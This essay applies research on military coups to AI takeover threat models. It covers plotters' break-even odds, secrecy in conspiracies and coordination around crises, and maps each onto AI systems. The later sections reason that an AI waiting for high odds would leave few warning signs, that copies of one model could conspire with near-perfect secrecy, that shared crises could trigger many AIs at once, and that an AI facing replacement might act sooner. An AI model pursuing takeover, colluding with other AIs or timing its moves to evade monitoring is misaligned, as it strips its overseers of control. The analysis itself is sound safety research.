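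Overconfidence would remove the ceiling. Suppose that plotters overestimate their chances by 20 percentage points. In the straight-line model, a 50 percent success rate still means that they act when their true chance passes 25 percent, but they believe that chance is 45 percent, so their real break-even probability is 45 percent. Overconfident plotters can therefore look more reckless than they are, because they demand good odds and wrongly believe they have them.

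Officers who attempt coups will tend to have overestimated their chances, even if officers as a group are not overconfident. For example, ten officers might each have a 30 percent chance of success and be willing to act only if they think their chance is at least 40 percent. If five of them estimate it at 50 percent and five at 10 percent, their average estimate is correct, but only the first five act. Those five expect to succeed 50 percent of the time, but their actual chance is 30 percent.

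Plotters in Venezuela made 13 attempts in Powell and Thyne's data and never succeeded, whereas nine of 13 attempts in Haiti worked. If each Venezuelan attempt had had an even chance, the probability of 13 failures in a row would be about one in 8,000. Either the plotters repeatedly misjudged their chances or they had so little to lose that they accepted poor odds. The African figures for the 2000s also fit misjudgement. Both the number of attempts and the success rate fell, as they would if coups had become harder and plotters were slow to notice. If plotters had simply become more cautious, attempts would have become rarer but more successful.

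An AI deciding whether to attempt a takeover would face the same kind of choice, but the coup data give no reason to put its chances at 50 percent. In the straight-line model, an AI that judged its chances correctly and acted only when they were at least 90 percent would take one opportunity in a hundred and succeed in 93 percent of its attempts. Its developers would see long periods of good behaviour and have very few failed attempts to learn from. If it instead acted whenever its chances were at least 5 percent, it would fail in about 63 percent of its attempts, and so would probably give more warning. A record without failed attempts is therefore better evidence against an AI that would act on low odds than against one that would wait for high odds.

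### Attempts per country per century

Powell and Thyne's updated data include 491 coup attempts. *Coups and regimes* reports that the data cover more than 12,000 country-years. If the total is 12,000, the average is 4.1 attempts per country per century, of which 2.0 succeeded. The Cline Center uses a broader definition and covers a longer period. If that period contains 12,500 country-years, the average is about 7 events per country per century, excluding conspiracies.

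Hardly any country is close to this average. Powell and Thyne found attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, while several of the lists they merged cover between 160 and 200 states, so about half of all countries had none. Bolivia had 23 attempts between 1950 and 1984, a rate of 66 per century. The eleven countries with the most attempts account for 31 percent of the world total. Even in Africa, nine of the 54 countries, including Botswana, Namibia and Tanzania, had no attempts up to 2022, while Sudan had 17.

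How often coups are tried also depends on the type of government. According to *coups and regimes*, military regimes make up 5.6 percent of country-years but face more than 22 percent of coups, about four times the average rate. Regimes built around one leader face coups at nearly twice the average rate, and those run by a dominant party at about three-quarters of it. Yet the success rate is close to 50 percent in all of them. The selection model can explain this if officers in some regimes get many more opportunities than officers in others but require similar odds of success before they act.

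Because attempts are so concentrated, the average is a poor forecast for any particular country. If every country averaged 4.1 attempts per century, arriving independently and at a steady rate, only about 2 percent would go a century without one. If half had twice that rate and the other half had no risk, the average would be the same, but slightly more than half would go a century without an attempt.

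### Would faster technological change bring more coups?

Some writers on AI risk extrapolate from these frequencies. They suggest that a typical country has had more than one coup or civil war per century, and that technological and economic change drives such events. If AI compresses a century of change into a few years, a century's worth of coups and wars might happen in those years too. By then people might own most of the wealth while AIs do the useful work and control the weapons, so it would not be surprising if humans ended up on the losing side.

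The first step is roughly right for the average country, though not for a typical one, since about half had no coup attempts in the six decades to 2010. The second step is much more doubtful. Suppose that AI packs a century of technological change into ten years. If the risk of a coup depends entirely on technological change, the average country should expect 4.1 attempts in that decade. If it depends only on the calendar, the country should expect 0.41. The truth could lie anywhere between, and the difference is large:

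| Share of coup risk that speeds up with technology | Expected attempts in the decade, average country | Chance of at least one | Chance in a country with a tenth of the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.1 | 98% | 34% |
| Half | 2.3 | 90% | 20% |
| A tenth | 0.8 | 54% | 7% |
| None | 0.4 | 34% | 4% |

The probabilities again assume that attempts occur independently and at a steady rate. The last column matters because the countries that build the most advanced AI may be much less prone to coups than the average country.

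The historical record gives little support for the top row. Technology kept advancing after the 1960s, but coups became rarer. Europe industrialised early and had 12 of the 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010. Chin and Kirkpatrick found that the African countries that had coups after 2020 were disproportionately poor. If technological change has a strong effect of its own on coups, other differences between countries and periods have hidden it.

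Many coups also happen around elections and inaugurations, which better technology would not make more frequent. Soldiers in Niger attacked the presidential palace in March 2021, two days before a new president was due to take office. In 2023, officers in Gabon announced a coup less than an hour after the president was declared the winner of an election, and in 2025 the army in Guinea-Bissau took power three days after the country voted. A decade would still contain only two or three presidential elections even if research moved very fast. For an AI, the equivalent events might be the release of its successor or a change in how its developers monitor it, and faster research could bring those closer together.

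A more careful version of the argument would focus on changes in who holds power instead of technology. The 1960s peak came when many African states were newly independent and had weak institutions. Perhaps coups become common when authority shifts quickly to new holders, as it would if companies and governments gave large parts of their work to AI within a few years. But those new states were also very poor and caught up in the Cold War, and we cannot tell from one wave of coups which of these conditions mattered most.

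Even if coups became more frequent as technological progress sped up, we could only forecast more coups of the kind in the data, in which one group of people replaces another. Forecasting that humans as a whole would lose power requires a separate argument that AIs would side with one another against people, and coup frequencies provide no evidence about that.

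## Grievance and opportunity as triggers

Average coup rates cannot explain why one army acts this year and another never does. Most explanations start from the premise that officers need both a reason to want the ruler gone and a reasonable chance of removing him. In the break-even formula, a grievance usually lowers the chance of success officers require before they act, while an opportunity raises their actual chance. Researchers can now identify vulnerable countries fairly well, but they still predict individual coups badly.

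### Finer's two conditions and Thompson's grievances

Samuel Finer, in *The Man on Horseback* (1962), separated an army's disposition to intervene in politics from its opportunity to do so. He treated disposition as a mixture of motive and mood, which are roughly what the officers want and how strongly they feel about it. The Egyptian officers who overthrew their king in 1952 had both. They were nationalists who resented the privileged effendi class, and their defeat in Palestine had left them enraged and humiliated.

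According to Belkin and Schofer's *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003), Finer thought opportunity had three sources: war, which makes civilians depend on the army; a civil war or power vacuum, which weakens the government; and popularity, which helps officers who want to replace it. Mathurin Houngnikpo, a security expert cited by Daily Maverick, lists ability separately from opportunity. A president's sudden death may give the whole army an opportunity, but a remote garrison without transport cannot act on it.

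William Thompson's *The Grievances of Military Coup-Makers* (1973) catalogued what plotters were unhappy about. Some grievances concerned the army as a whole, such as its budget or its independence from politicians. Others concerned particular officers or factions, such as a colonel's expected dismissal, and others concerned the country, such as corruption.

Thompson later tested the idea that civilian rulers neglect soldiers' interests more than military rulers do. If they do, the army-wide grievances, which he called corporate, should lie behind a larger share of the coups against civilians. Thompson's *Corporate Coup-Maker Grievances And Types Of Regime Targets* (1980) examined 229 coups between 1946 and 1970 and found no statistically significant difference worldwide, which suggests that soldiers have these grievances under military rulers too. Only the Asian coups gave the idea any real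 support.

A catalogue of coups also cannot show how often officers with the same grievance stayed loyal. Belkin and Schofer note that all armies have grievances, and that almost every army includes people who dislike the government. In Powell's example, Honduran officers removed President Zelaya in 2009 after he tried to abolish presidential term limits, and officers in Niger removed President Tandja in 2010 after he had abolished them. Ecuador, Nicaragua, Chad and Algeria all loosened or abolished term limits at around the same time, but their leaders were not removed in coups.

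### Poverty, recessions and the coup trap

Statistical tests deal with this problem by including countries and years without coups. In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, Londregan and Poole (1990) used data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that poor countries were significantly more likely to have a coup. The Globalist, describing what is evidently the same study, reports that each doubling of income per person reduced the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. At that rate, a country four times as rich as its neighbour would be 64 to 91 percent less likely to have a successful coup.

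Londregan and Poole left failed coups out of their main analysis because, as they put it, there is no such thing as half a coup. Their result therefore cannot show whether poverty leads to more attempts or makes attempts more likely to succeed.

The "coup trap" in their title is the tendency of coups to repeat. When Belkin and Schofer re-estimated a nearly identical model on data from 1960 to 2000, their coefficients implied that each additional coup in the past ten years raised the odds of another by 78 percent. They suggest that a coup makes force look like an acceptable way to change a government, damages the courts and legislatures that might prevent the next one, and leaves the winners facing rival units that could do the same to them. But some of the pattern may simply reflect lasting weaknesses that the model doesn't measure and that make a country prone to both the first coup and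 the second.

Recessions seem to affect coup risk separately from poverty. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* presents a model in which people cannot observe an autocrat's policies directly and so judge him by the economy. In its data, a recession in the previous year raises the probability of a coup attempt by an average of 47 percent, while income level has only a weak effect. If an autocracy normally faced a 5 percent risk each year, a recession would raise it to about 7 percent, so an attempt that year would still be very unlikely.

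### Structural risk and passing triggers

Belkin and Schofer distinguish between slow-changing conditions that make a country vulnerable to coups and short-term triggers that may determine when one happens. They count officers' grievances and economic crises as triggers, and argue that triggers cannot cause a coup in a country that is not already vulnerable.

They measured vulnerability with an index that has three parts: the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the regime, and whether a successful coup had occurred in the past ten years. For civil society they used membership of international non-governmental organisations, and for legitimacy they used ratings of how open and well organised political competition was. They then sorted 5,463 country-years, from 167 states between 1960 and 2000, into four equal groups:

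| Structural risk | Country-years | Coups and failed attempts | Rate per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1,366 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Second quarter | 1,365 | 46 | 3.4 |
| Third quarter | 1,363 | 76 | 5.6 |
| Highest quarter | 1,369 | 198 | 14.5 |

Countries in the highest-scoring group had coups or coup attempts nearly 30 times as often as those in the lowest. The index exaggerates this contrast somewhat, since a recent coup raises a country's score. But the index still helped predict coups when Belkin and Schofer accounted for recent coups separately.

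Another of their models leaves out the index and includes several possible influences side by side. Its coefficients imply the following differences between countries that are otherwise alike:

| Difference | Odds of a coup or attempt in a given year |
|---|---|
| One more coup in the past ten years | 28% higher |
| Twice the income per person | 24% lower |
| One more strike, riot, assassination or similar event | 9% higher |
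| Military or partly military government | about 6.5 times as high |
| A war in the past ten years | 2% higher |

The effect of a recent coup is much smaller in this model than in the simpler one, probably because coups tend to create military governments, and this model has a separate variable for military government.

The figure for unrest fits cases such as Egypt in 2013 and Burkina Faso in 2014, where the army removed a leader after huge protests. Protest may also show officers how their colleagues are likely to react. But Belkin and Schofer warn that some of their data give only the year of an event, so they can't always tell whether the unrest caused the coup or followed it.

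*The Coup Trap* (Brosio 2025) lists competitive elections and economic development among the conditions that affect a country's risk of repeated coups. Elections may make coups less likely by giving people another way to remove their leaders. But in a country that is already vulnerable, an election can determine when an attempt occurs, as it seems to have done in Gabon in 2023.

The near-zero figure for war is surprising because Belkin and Schofer thought there was good earlier evidence linking coups to war and military defeat. Their measure may be too crude, since it treats a victory nine years ago the same as a defeat last month. In Niger, the fighting seems to have mattered a great deal. Salah Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026) links the August 2026 coup attempt to anger among junior officers and frontline soldiers, who were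 suffering in a war against jihadist groups and had little influence over how their commanders fought it. In 2025, soldiers at one garrison had mutinied over living conditions and supply shortages, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. The junta's leader had justified the 2023 coup by citing the previous government's failures in the same war. The war gave soldiers a grievance both times, but only the 2023 coup succeeded.

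### What predicts success

Belkin and Schofer try to explain coup attempts and say that they do not explain success rates. Powell modelled the two separately, using data on 151 states from the early 1960s to 2008. The first stage estimates the probability of an attempt in every country-year. The second estimates the probability that an attempt succeeds, and corrects for the fact that countries where officers attempt coups are not a random sample.

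He found that the structure and funding of the armed forces predict both whether a coup is attempted and whether it succeeds. For instance, rulers who divide their forces face fewer attempts, and those attempts are less likely to succeed. After accounting for these military characteristics, he found that economic conditions have little effect of their own. They matter mainly because a richer government can spend more on keeping its army loyal or divided. According to the abstract of *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which covers 1961 to 2000, military characteristics are also far more important than economic ones.

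Londregan and Poole's result has another possible explanation. Poor governments may have more coups because they cannot afford to prevent them, rather than because poverty angers officers. Both explanations predict much the same pattern across countries, so the result on income alone cannot show which is right.

The success of a coup is harder to predict than the attempt because plotters usually don't act when their chances look poor. If a factor still predicts success among actual attempts, plotters probably misjudged it or accepted the risk.

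### How well the models forecast

Researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups without reaching a consensus. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) tested 66 of them in roughly three million combinations to find out which results hold when the statistical model changes. Slow economic growth, previous coups and other political violence were among the most reliable predictors of a coup attempt.

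Even good predictors make weak forecasts when the event is rare. Belkin and Schofer's best model issued a warning whenever it put the risk for a country-year above 8 percent. It gave a warning for two-thirds of the years that had a coup or attempt, but 78 percent of its warnings were false alarms. From their published rates we can recover the approximate numbers:

| | Coup or attempt | Neither | Chance of a coup or attempt |
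|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 142 | 513 | 22% |
| Model gave no warning | 71 | 3,524 | 2% |
| All country-years | 213 | 4,037 | 5% |

A warning therefore raises the estimated risk from 5 to 22 percent. That is useful to an insurer or a foreign ministry, but it doesn't identify the month of the coup or the officers involved. The model did surprisingly well on countries with no coup or attempt since 1945, predicting 23 of the 30 first attempts. About five in six of its warnings for those countries were also false, however. Belkin and Schofer appear to have tested the model on the same years they used to build it, so it would probably do worse on future coups.

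It is especially hard to tell high-risk countries apart using structural measures. *Rethinking Coup Risk* points out that sub-Saharan African states have similar armies and share many vulnerabilities, which makes it hard to say which governments will fall. Faster-moving data may help. In *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, London School of Economics students studied 150 countries over four decades and found that rapid political and economic changes predicted coups more reliably than long-run levels alone. This is consistent with Belkin and Schofer, since a sudden decline may be most dangerous in an already vulnerable country.

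### Why most armies never try

Of the quarter of country-years with the highest structural risk, 87 percent passed without a coup attempt, as did almost all of those in the lowest quarter. Many armies in the lowest quarter were far stronger than any civilian force in their countries. These included the armies of the United States and Britain, and Belkin and Schofer record no coup attempt by either in 41 years.

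Countries can avoid coups for very different reasons. When Belkin and Schofer wrote in 2003, neither France nor Syria had had a successful coup for more than thirty years. In their view, France was safe because its institutions made a coup almost unthinkable, whereas Syria's rulers faced a serious risk of one and held it off with patronage, rival forces and the promotion of loyal ethnic groups. Without these measures, plots would probably have followed.

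Researchers usually attribute the restraint of armies like France's to wealth, legitimacy, professional norms or expected resistance. Wealth gives officers comfortable careers to lose, but it also makes the state more valuable to seize. Research that Belkin and Schofer cite suggests that growing richer made coups more common in poor countries and less common in moderately wealthy ones.

Legitimacy means that citizens and elites accept the government's right to make rules. If officers share that belief, it inhibits them from attempting a coup. They may also see other people's acceptance of the government as a practical obstacle. The political scientist Juan Linz thought military leaders were unlikely to turn on a government unless they felt that a significant part of society had also stopped believing in it.

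Samuel Huntington argued that professional norms lead officers to leave politics to the politicians. Finer put more weight on efficient civilian government, which gives an army little reason to step in. Professionalism alone doesn't explain restraint, since many professional armies have carried out coups and some unprofessional ones have not.

Expected resistance lowers p, the chance of success. When Wolfgang Kapp and his supporters occupied the chancellery in Berlin in 1920, the government escaped to Dresden, workers' councils organised a general strike, and Kapp had to flee the country. In Bolivia in October 1979, a trade union federation called strikes after a garrison revolted, and the troops went back to barracks. An army that expects such resistance may conclude that it could not govern even if it captured the government buildings.

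The data can't reliably separate these explanations. Rich countries tend to have strong civil societies (the correlation in Belkin and Schofer's data is 0.63), and strikers are more likely to defend a government they consider legitimate. When Belkin and Schofer added their structural index to the model based on Londregan and Poole's, the coefficient on wealth shrank by about two-fifths. So part of what looked like an effect of wealth may come from institutions, or from something the two share. Models of this kind leave out professional norms because nobody has a worldwide measure of them.

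The United States' long record without a coup began with an army too weak to carry one out, whatever its officers believed. According to Powell, the new republic cut its army to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon afterwards to 80 privates and their officers. Its leaders feared a standing army and made sure that it couldn't threaten them. A modern reader could easily make the mistake of crediting the early part of that record to the officers' beliefs.

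The difference matters when an army becomes stronger. New weapons may remove officers' reason for restraint if they only fear resistance, but not if they think a coup is wrong.

### Disposition and opportunity in an AI

For an AI, disposition corresponds to misaligned goals, and opportunity to access and capability. Houngnikpo's distinction between opportunity and ability helps separate access from capability. A company gives an AI access by connecting it to the company's computers and letting it act without approval. Capability is what the AI can do with that access. Even a brilliant AI could have a poor chance of taking over from an isolated computer, as could a mediocre one that had every password.

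The disposition to seize power probably varies less among copies of an AI than among army officers. Officers have separate careers and opinions, so almost every army contains a few who would welcome a coup, and the difficulty for plotters is finding enough of them. Copies of one AI system come from the same training, so if one has goals that favour a takeover, most of the others may too, although different instructions and information could still lead them to different choices. Training might also leave every copy without such goals. Coup researchers can assume that some grievance always exists and concentrate on opportunity, but an AI's developers cannot assume that a grievance is present or that it is absent. An AI could also become more willing to act, even with unchanged goals, if it learned that its developers planned to replace it.

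### One crisis, many AIs

In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith considers how a crisis could affect many AIs at once. He starts from the possibility that no single AI could ever take over alone, perhaps because other AIs help keep it in check. People could still lose control if several AIs plotted together, or if many sought power within a short period without agreeing to.

Cutting off communication between AIs might prevent a joint plot, but it would not prevent many separate attempts. A war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown in the social order, to use Carlsmith's examples, could make an attempt more likely to succeed for many AIs at once, and each might decide to act for that reason. In the formula, p rises for all of them together and passes the break-even probability for those that are usually just below it.

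When AIs share a trigger, a rare event can be far more dangerous than one would expect from each AI's record. Suppose ten AIs each have a 1 percent chance of attempting to seize power in a given year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten act in the same year is one in 10²⁰. If instead each acts if and only if a major war breaks out, and the chance of such a war that year is 1 percent, each AI's own risk is still 1 percent, but the chance that all ten act together is also 1 percent.

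Carlsmith adds that the first attempt might set off others. It could create the disorder that other AIs need, or they might join it to share in the gains. They might also fear that if people caught the first AI, closer supervision would spoil their own chances later. The time between attempts therefore matters a great deal. If a second AI escapes its developers' control six months after the first, people may already have dealt with the first. They would have much less time to do so if the escapes were a few days apart.

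Carlsmith also quotes Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who expects an unrecoverable failure to happen during a period of heightened vulnerability. As people hand more work to AI, they gradually become less able to recover from a large failure. A war or serious cyberattack temporarily reduces that ability further, so people will probably first lose it during a crisis. A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested that the triggering event need not weaken anybody, because almost any visible event could serve as a signal if enough AIs treated it as one.

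The coup data support part of this argument. Coup attempts are more common after recessions and unrest, and crises are central to Finer's account of opportunity. The evidence that one country's coup sets off others nearby is weaker, and Belkin and Schofer rated it poor. But armies in neighbouring countries have different rulers to overthrow, so a coup in one country does little to weaken the government in another. AIs that seek power from the same people would be more like units of a single army, where one unit's revolt can immediately improve the others' chances. Carlsmith's argument also depends on many AIs being misaligned, and a crisis doesn't make that more likely.

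### Would greater capability be enough?

Military strength by itself is a poor predictor of coups. Belkin and Schofer found neither a convincing theory nor good statistical evidence linking army size to coups, and some of the world's strongest armies have had the fewest. Their officers may be more content and the institutions around them stronger, so their restraint doesn't prove that strength is harmless in an actor with a reason to rebel.

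Under this formula, a gain in capability alone should trigger a takeover attempt only by an AI that is already willing to take over at some achievable chance of success and doesn't expect a better chance by waiting. Suppose an improvement raises an AI's chance of success from 10 to 40 percent, while its goals and treatment stay the same. That is enough to trigger an attempt if the AI's break-even probability is 30 percent, but not if it is 60 percent. No improvement will be enough if the AI does not want control or refuses to seize it at any odds.

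The AI also has to gain relative to the people and systems that would resist it. If the company's monitoring improves as quickly as the AI does, p may not change. Carlsmith recommends keeping the rest of the world strong enough that no single AI could take over, which would keep p low whatever the AI wanted. He also notes that there may be no clear moment when an AI becomes able to take over. Each new system might instead have a somewhat better chance than the last.

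An army's power over its own government usually changes slowly, so crises and grievances stand out as triggers in the coup data. If AI systems keep improving faster than the defences against them, the chance of a successful takeover could rise year after year. It could eventually pass the break-even probability of any AI that had one below 100 percent, without a crisis or a new grievance. Past coups offer little evidence about this situation.

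Developers also rarely increase an AI's capability without changing anything else about it. An army that buys better tanks keeps the same officers, but a company often makes its AI more capable by training it further or building a new system. Either step can also change the AI's goals, for better or worse. The earlier system's good behaviour is then weak evidence about the new one, which may have both a better chance of taking over and a different motive for trying.

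## How plotters recruit and why others join or stand aside

The break-even formula describes one person deciding whether to take a gamble, but no officer can overthrow a government by himself. He has to recruit others, and anyone he approaches might report him. Plotters therefore have reason to keep their numbers small, so most of the army learns of the coup only after it starts. The outcome then depends largely on what the other officers do, and each of them is trying to guess what the rest will do. AIs that are copies of one system might find it much easier to recruit each other and to predict what the others will do.

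### The secrecy problem

Suppose each member of a plot has a 2 percent chance of betraying it, independently of the others. The chance that all n members keep quiet is then 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 percent for a plot of 10 and 13 percent for a plot of 100.

Even these figures overstate the chance of secrecy, because people who turn a plotter down can also report him. If half the people he approaches refuse, he has to approach about 20 to recruit 10. The chance of secrecy then falls to 0.67, assuming that those who refuse are no more likely to talk than those who join.

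On the other hand, a larger plot is stronger once it moves. The success figures below are invented, but they show the trade-off:

| Members | Chance the plot stays secret | Chance of success if it does | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

Of these three sizes, the plotter does best with 30 members, although 100 would make the coup itself almost certain to succeed. He has to win over everyone else after the coup begins, when he no longer needs to keep it secret. About half of overt coup attempts succeed, a rate that corresponds to the third column, not the last.

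### Backing the likely winner

Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this later stage decides most coups. He interviewed coup participants for 300 hours and assembled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, which Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains as a situation where everyone has an incentive to do what others are doing. Officers therefore choose a side according to what they think other officers will do.

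*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (2017), a review of Singh's book by the historian Danny Orbach, reports what officers in Ghana told Singh. Most said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they backed. They wanted to protect themselves and their soldiers, so they backed whichever side seemed more likely to win. One major, Abubakar Sulemana, sprained his ankle jumping out of a window to avoid being shot by Jerry Rawlings, a plotter who later became president.

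An officer in this position has a different problem from the plotter's, because staying loyal is no longer safe. Suppose he suffers 100 units of harm if he backs the losing side and none if he backs the winner. If he stands aside, he suffers 20 units whoever wins, since neither side will trust him afterwards. If he thinks the coup has a probability q of succeeding, his expected harm is 100(1 − q) if he joins and 100q if he defends the government. He should join if q is above 0.8, defend the government if q is below 0.2, and otherwise stand aside.

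If he also dislikes the plotters' politics, and helping them therefore lowers his payoff by another 10, he will join only if q is above 0.9. That change in the threshold is fairly small compared with the effect a radio announcement might have, if it persuaded him that the coup's chances were 95 percent instead of 30. If his dislike lowers his payoff by more than 20, he will never join. But he will still stand aside once he thinks the plotters will probably win, which may be enough for the coup to succeed.

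This is why Singh thinks plotters should seize the main broadcasting station and use it to announce that they have already won and that almost the whole military supports them, rather than to argue that their cause is just. The announcement may be false when they make it, but it can become true if enough officers believe it.

The failed Soviet coup of 1991, one of Singh's case studies, shows the same process working against the plotters. As Orbach recounts it, the junta had far more military power than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed it, but neither side could silence the other. Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that the plotters were decrepit, elderly generals with no backing, and that officers and soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. By the time they were due to attack the parliament building, the plotters themselves were almost certain that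 their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

### Does rank matter more than force or popularity?

Singh's other case studies are seven attempts in Ghana, which he groups by their leaders' rank. The attempts of 1975 and 1978 came from the top of the military, those of 1967 and 1972 from the middle, and those of May 1979, June 1979 and 1981 from the bottom. In his worldwide data, the chance of success rises with rank. Generals have connections and influence that help them control what other officers hear, so they can make a coup look settled before anybody resists. Lower-ranking officers have to rely more on force, and their attempts more often lead to bloodshed. Other research also finds that coups from the top succeed much more often.

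Part of this gap may come from caution rather than influence. A general already has a comfortable life, so he may wait for better odds than a corporal would. In the straight-line model used earlier to interpret the overall success rate, plotters who wait for better odds succeed more often even with the same opportunities. Those who act only when their chances are at least 50 percent succeed 67 percent of the time, while those who act whenever their chances are at least 10 percent succeed 40 percent of the time.

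Singh contrasts his theory with one that treats coups as battles, which Orbach associates with Edward Luttwak. On that view, the side with more speed, better intelligence and greater tactical skill usually wins. Singh replies that neither side wants a civil war that would ruin the country it hopes to rule, so both are reluctant to use much force, and the losers usually surrender or flee. Luttwak might accept much of this. In the preface to the revised edition of *Coup d'État*, he describes guns as "an aid to persuasion" and writes that coups rarely succeed if the plotters use them much. Tanks in the street may matter mainly because they affect who other officers think will win.

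Singh also rejects the idea that a coup resembles an election among officers, in which the more popular side wins. Orbach thinks he goes too far here. On 20 July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state. While nobody knew whether Hitler was alive, the plotters' assurances that the whole army had joined them influenced many officers. But they had failed to capture the radio stations, and late that afternoon the propaganda minister, Goebbels, broadcast the news that Hitler had survived. Even supporters of the plot began to desert. The plotters kept saying the army was behind them, but nobody believed it, because both sides assumed German soldiers would not turn against a living Hitler.

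Orbach's other main example is a coup attempt in Japan in February 1936, when junior officers leading more than a thousand soldiers murdered several political and military leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's leadership was divided, and some officers were considering joining. Then the emperor ordered the army to crush the rebels and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against them himself. Many Japanese regarded him as divine, so no important officer could go on supporting the coup. It lasted three more days only because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

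Singh's theory can accommodate both cases if ideology works through expectations. A Japanese officer who privately cared nothing for the emperor would still have abandoned the rebels, because he would have expected his colleagues to obey the emperor. But this is a substantial concession, because it means a belief most officers share can defeat a coup by leading even those who don't hold it to abandon the plotters. An AI that expected most other AIs to refuse to help with a takeover might also hold back, even if it had no objection of its own.

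Orbach also criticises Singh's choice of evidence, because the data begin in 1950, which leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan, and because seven of the eight case studies come from one country. This criticism applies more to the case studies than to the statistics. Mitchell Sutton, another reviewer, praises the quality of the data and notes that Singh's statistical methods allow for the rarity of coups.

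The advice about broadcasting is outdated. In 2016, Turkish plotters occupied a major television station and announced that they had taken power, roughly as Singh would have recommended. But President Erdogan addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and every major opposition party condemned the coup. In his revised preface, Luttwak makes the same point about seizing "the radio station", since even a very small country may now have a dozen. Officers still need to know what other officers will do, but plotters can no longer easily control that information.

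### How public events help officers coordinate

Officers can also learn about one another from events the plotters did not stage. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson 2014) models a country in which citizens decide whether to protest and members of the elite decide whether to attempt a coup. Each citizen knows a little about how weak the government is. A large protest combines what they know into one signal that every member of the elite can see.

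In the model, elites "overreact" to protests, meaning they respond more strongly than what the protests reveal about the government would justify by itself. Suppose an officer hears privately from a friend in the treasury that the government is nearly bankrupt. He now knows it is weak, but not whether other officers have heard. If he sees a huge crowd outside the palace, he knows that the other officers have seen it too, and that they know he has. He may learn less about the government's weakness from the crowd than from his friend, but the crowd is much more useful for predicting what his colleagues will do.

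In *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, Johnson and Thyne give other reasons why protests might encourage coups. Protests suggest that the government is illegitimate and may make foreign powers less likely to punish the people who remove it. Johnson and Thyne expect these effects to be strongest when protests are peaceful or close to the capital.

Public events can also discourage officers. In the model in Little's *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (2017), many officers are willing to join a coup only if others do. If the government has survived earlier attempts, everyone knows that it is fairly strong, and everyone knows that the others know. Officers may then not rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others not to. This and the coup trap could both be true, because a successful coup installs a new government that hasn't yet survived any attempts. The model doesn't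 show that officers must hold back, because it also has other equilibria, meaning other patterns of behaviour that would hold once everybody expected them.

### Conspiracies of copies

If every plotter is a copy of one AI and the copies all decide alike, either all of them betray the plot or none do. The chance of secrecy therefore stays at 0.98 however many copies there are.

Real copies would fall between this and an ordinary conspiracy, because they share the same training but have different instructions and information. Most systems' output is also partly random, so even copies in identical situations may act differently.

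We can represent this by supposing that training has one of two results. With probability 0.9, it produces an AI whose copies each have only a 0.1 percent chance of betraying a plot. With probability 0.1, it produces one whose copies each have a 19.1 percent chance. A randomly chosen copy still betrays with probability 0.02, as before, but the copies now tend to be reliable or unreliable together:

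| Members | Independent humans | Copies with a shared tendency | Copies that decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 600 million | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Even this imperfect similarity makes a conspiracy of a hundred about six times as likely to stay secret.

Some writers on AI risk think the checks that restrain people might fail to restrain AIs, and one of the main reasons they give is that AIs could conspire more easily. A large human conspiracy needs thousands of people, and at least one of them will probably cause trouble. A company's AIs probably all descend from a few large models that it trained in similar ways, so they may share goals and a willingness to cooperate against people. If so, a conspiracy among them would resemble a deal between a handful of parties, which humans often manage to make. Five groups of copies,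 each deciding as one, would have about a 90 percent chance of keeping a secret if each group independently had a 2 percent chance of betraying it.

These AIs might also be writing the company's software and training its next models, so misalignment in one model could spread to others. A conspiracy across several companies would be harder because the AIs would have less in common. Under this argument, one group might prefer a deal with people to one with other AIs, but people probably wouldn't know how to respond if the AIs all began accusing one another.

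A betrayal exposes a plot only if somebody believes it. If people dismiss half of all warnings, each member's chance of exposing the plot falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, and a plot of 100 independent members stays secret with probability 0.37 instead of 0.13. If AIs became so capable that people could not check any of their accusations, informing on a plot might achieve nothing.

Similarity can also protect people. If training succeeds in making an AI report plots, nearly every copy will do so, and a plotter would have almost nobody to recruit. Copies that share a design can also have conflicting interests. If every copy wants a high score for its own work, two copies can compete as much as two ambitious colonels. The argument that similarity helps plotters is strongest for copies that want the same result for the world and do not care which of them brings it about.

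### Carlsmith's four forms of advantage

How much any of this matters depends on whether an AI needs allies. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage according to how many AIs would have to act, and whether they would have to act together. The last column gives a rough military equivalent:

| Form of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Military equivalent |
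|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | One general's own troops can take the capital |
| Coordination | Several AIs try together, and are able to coordinate | Several commanders agree on a plot |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Separate garrisons revolt in the same week |
| Long-term correlation | Several AIs seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Commanders take over one province after another for years |

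Carlsmith recommends preventing a unilateral advantage, but developers may need other powerful AIs to do that. For instance, defending computers against a very capable AI hacker might require an equally capable AI defender. If the two cooperated, they could have enough power to take over. Similarly, a ruler who raises a second army to watch the first may worry that the two will join forces.

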